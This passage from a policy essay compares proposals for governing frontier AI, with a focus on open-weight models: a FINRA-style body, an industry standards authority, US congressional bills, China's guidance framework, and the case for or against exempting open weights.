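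### What a full design would do to open weights

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) is the most detailed proposal. It would require every developer that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, to join the body. By the usual formula, a developer training a model with 200 billion weights would need about 83 trillion tokens of text to reach 10²⁶ operations, so small distilled models would fall far below. Thomas accepts that compute is an imprecise measure and wants a capability test to replace it eventually. The supervising agency would make that change, because companies that vote on the rules have an interest in where the threshold is set.

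Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. The developers would elect the industry governors together, so no company would have its own seat. FINRA now has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups, a rule meant to produce governors the industry respects. With FINRA's numbers, a candidate would need six of the ten industry votes, so five industry governors could keep an independent seat empty. If they kept three empty, industry would have a majority of ten to nine. The law would need to prevent this, for example by letting the independent governors fill any seat that has been vacant for six months.

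This matters to open-weight developers because most of the companies above 10²⁶ operations make their money from closed models. A big American developer that publishes weights would have a vote, but a university group or a company that runs other people's models would not. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without voting. Thomas supports excluding them, arguing that foreign nationals cannot get clearance for secret tests and that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules. Nguyen and colleagues want reserved seats for allied governments and public interest groups, because other countries will hesitate to trust an industry-funded American body.

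One possible compromise between the two positions is to let foreign open-weight developers comment on drafts and get reasoned answers, without giving them a vote or access to classified tests. This is feasible because most arguments about thresholds, margins and report formats don't require secret information. Chinese companies publish many of the models that Americans download, and they are more likely to follow a format they helped shape.

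For open-weight models, Thomas puts the duty on the businesses that run them. Foreign developers who publish weights have no incentive to comply, so the government would keep a registry of cleared open-weight models and test them at public expense. American businesses could deploy only registered models. If a model failed, someone could propose a fix and pay for a second test. Each business would also have to declare, under penalty, that it had not fine-tuned the model in a way that weakened its safeguards or made it more dangerous.

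The registry has several advantages. It does not need a developer in Hangzhou to cooperate, small developers do not have to pay for tests, and one test serves every business that uses the model. It would also stop a bank or hospital from running a model that has failed the test.

The declaration is harder to defend. Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident, so a hospital that fine-tuned a registered model on medical notes could sign the declaration in good faith and be wrong. It would be fairer to penalise only businesses that meant to weaken the safeguards or skipped a simple test the registry provides. The test would take a few hours and compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

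Thomas concedes that a determined user will get around any block on foreign models, but argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. That is plausible for accidents and careless products, but less so for the worst cases, since someone planning an attack doesn't need to deploy anything commercially. The registry governs how businesses use a model after publication. It has little effect on a foreign developer's decision to publish, beyond the threat of losing American business customers.

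The body's staff would audit developers throughout training and release, and try to settle any disagreement. If that failed, the dispute would go to a formal decision, which could be appealed to the board, then the supervising agency, then a federal court. Heavy penalties, such as suspending a model, would stay with the agency. This process is better than any in the Internet bodies, but it may be too slow for both sides. A closed developer can keep earning from its older models while it appeals, but an open-weight developer whose model is three months from being obsolete could win after nobody wants the model any more. A fixed deadline of a few weeks for disputes over unreleased weights would help.

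All this requires an Act of Congress. In the meantime, Thomas suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to sponsor a voluntary agreement that protects the companies from antitrust suits, and federal agencies could buy only from companies that follow the resulting standards.

### The companies' own authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to create a standards body without waiting for Congress. OpenAI disclosed the effort on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, the companies had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, as The Information first reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

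Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted a federal supervisor. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the idea stalled when a draft executive order won too little support inside the Trump administration. The planned Standards Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undecided.

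FINRA's rules bind brokers because they cannot do business with the public without joining, and the SEC can step in if FINRA is too lenient with its members. A private body of three companies has no such supervisor. It can expel a member, which would hurt that member's reputation somewhat, but it has no power over a developer that never joined. If it pressed cloud companies to refuse uncertified models, the excluded developers could accuse three competitors of conspiring against them, and they might have a case. Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for this reason.

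The founders know something about open weights, since OpenAI and Google have both released open-weight models. But those two companies earn far more from closed models, and a testing standard written by the three founders would naturally start from a service with filters and accounts. If they want open-weight developers to use the standard, they should invite some to join before the first draft. Certified auditors are the most promising part of the plan, provided they have to show that they can remove a model's safeguards and retrain it. A small developer could hire one without joining anything.

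### Bills in Congress and guidance in China

Congress could supply the missing authority, but Duball says it is at an impasse, and Trump opposes federal legislation. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares the main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, none of which is law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

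The three proposals' effect on open weights would depend largely on when the government may act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. If "release" includes publishing weights, this is the strongest protection in the three proposals, because it applies before publication, which cannot be undone. It would also burden open-weight developers more, because a regulator with doubts about a model cannot attach conditions such as identity checks to a download. A power to block a model only after its release would not affect copies people had already saved.

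Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would probably change little for either kind of developer until the regulator found a model dangerous enough to block. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. A closed developer can usually find out what its model did and on whose instructions, but an open-weight developer cannot, because someone else may have retrained the model and given it new tools. Congress would have to decide whether an open-weight developer is liable only for the model it released or also for changes others made to it. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Open-weight models trail closed ones by much less than that, so by then people could probably download models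 well beyond today's best closed ones.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* is guidance with no penalties. State cybersecurity bodies wrote version 2.0, from September 2025, with companies and research institutes, and a third version has followed. Version 2.0 grades risk by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. It warns that flaws in an open-source model can spread to whatever others build on it, and that criminals can misuse such a model. Separate binding rules from 2023 require companies to register the generative AI services they offer to the public in China with the authorities. Publishing model weights is not in itself such a service, so the decision to publish rests mostly with the company. This makes DeepSeek's own release policy important.

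### Whether to exempt open weights

Supporters of an exemption worry first that businesses will build on Chinese models if American open-weight developers have to wait for tests and Chinese ones do not. By Raschka's December estimates, the best American open-weight model already trailed the best Chinese one by about three months, and a 30-day review would lengthen that gap by a third.

A month's wait is avoidable, however. Government testers could work alongside the developer's testers while the model is in training, and they could pass a model weaker than the best downloadable one after a quick check, as DeepSeek's policy does in its lowest tier. By the same estimates, most American open-weight models would now qualify for the quick check. Only an American model that overtook the best downloadable one would face a full review, and the government has the most reason to examine that model.

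Another reason the White House's sources gave is that open models are not yet as capable as the top American products. That may well be true, but it is an argument for a capability threshold. A threshold would leave weaker open models alone today but catch the first dangerous one, which a blanket exemption would let through. And some weaker models are already dangerous, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed.

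Open models are worth testing even though anyone can modify them afterwards, because a worst-case test includes those modifications and the developer cannot add a filter once the weights are public. If a government could test only one of two equally capable models before release, it should choose the one whose weights are about to become public.

The case for a safe harbour is stronger. A safe harbour protects people from liability as long as they meet stated conditions. American copyright law has one for websites that remove users' infringing files when the copyright owner notifies them. Volunteers and universities cannot insure themselves against everything a stranger might do with a model, and a few large lawsuits could leave model publishing to companies that can afford to fight in court.

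Critics can reply that someone then has to bear the loss. If a criminal uses a published model to shut down a hospital and the police never find the criminal, protecting the developer leaves the hospital and its patients to bear it. This is a decisive objection to unconditional protection, but a much weaker one to a safe harbour that developers get only if they meet certain conditions. These could be a worst-case test on the exact file, an independent repeat of that test above the threshold, filtered training data, and a public report. Open-weight developers can meet all of these without controlling anybody's copy. Thomas's charge on computing could help to compensate victims, since it would also apply to open-weight models running on American servers.

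Developers would also compete to qualify for a full exemption. A company that sends its weights only to paying business customers, or makes users tick a box before downloading, might call its model open and avoid review. The European guidelines needed a detailed definition just to settle who may skip some paperwork. A company whose model seemed likely to do badly in a review could avoid it by publishing the weights. The company would lose income, so this is unlikely for the most valuable models but quite possible for the next tier down.

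Excusing open-weight developers only from the duties that require control over copies of a model makes more sense than excusing them from the whole rule. The EU's code comes closest to this approach. The American testing framework does the opposite by dropping pre-release testing, which open-weight developers are well placed to undergo.

| Process | Who takes part | Can open-weight developers comply? | How do disputes end? | Threshold | What makes it bind |
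|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Almost 1,000 participants, with thirteen experts deciding | Mostly. Meta refused to sign, Mistral signed. | The Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can review its fines | 10²⁵ operations, then limits that each developer proposes | Fines and withdrawal orders since August 2026 |
| White House testing framework | The administration and large American companies | Exempt, according to people familiar with it | Companies may decline | The top American closed models | Nothing formal |
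| Joint Commitment | Six companies and the president | Yes, except for monitoring copies | No procedure announced | None | Reputation |
| Hassabis's plan | American industry, under federal supervision | Yes for the review, less clearly for the condition on deployment | Left open | Frontier models, tested for hacking, biology and deception | Voluntary at first, later a condition of deployment |
| Thomas's design | Developers above the line and a majority of independent governors | Businesses that run the models carry most of the burden | Board, then agency, then federal court | 10²⁶ operations, later a capability test | A law, which Congress has not passed |
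| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Depends on the tests it writes | Undecided | Undecided | Membership |
| The three bills in Congress | Congress and a new regulator | Testing yes, though refusal would hit them harder | The regulator can block a model | Government evaluations | Nothing until one passes |
| China's framework, version 2.0 | State bodies, companies and research institutes | Yes | No procedure, since it is advice | Grades of risk by use, intelligence and scale | Nothing directly |
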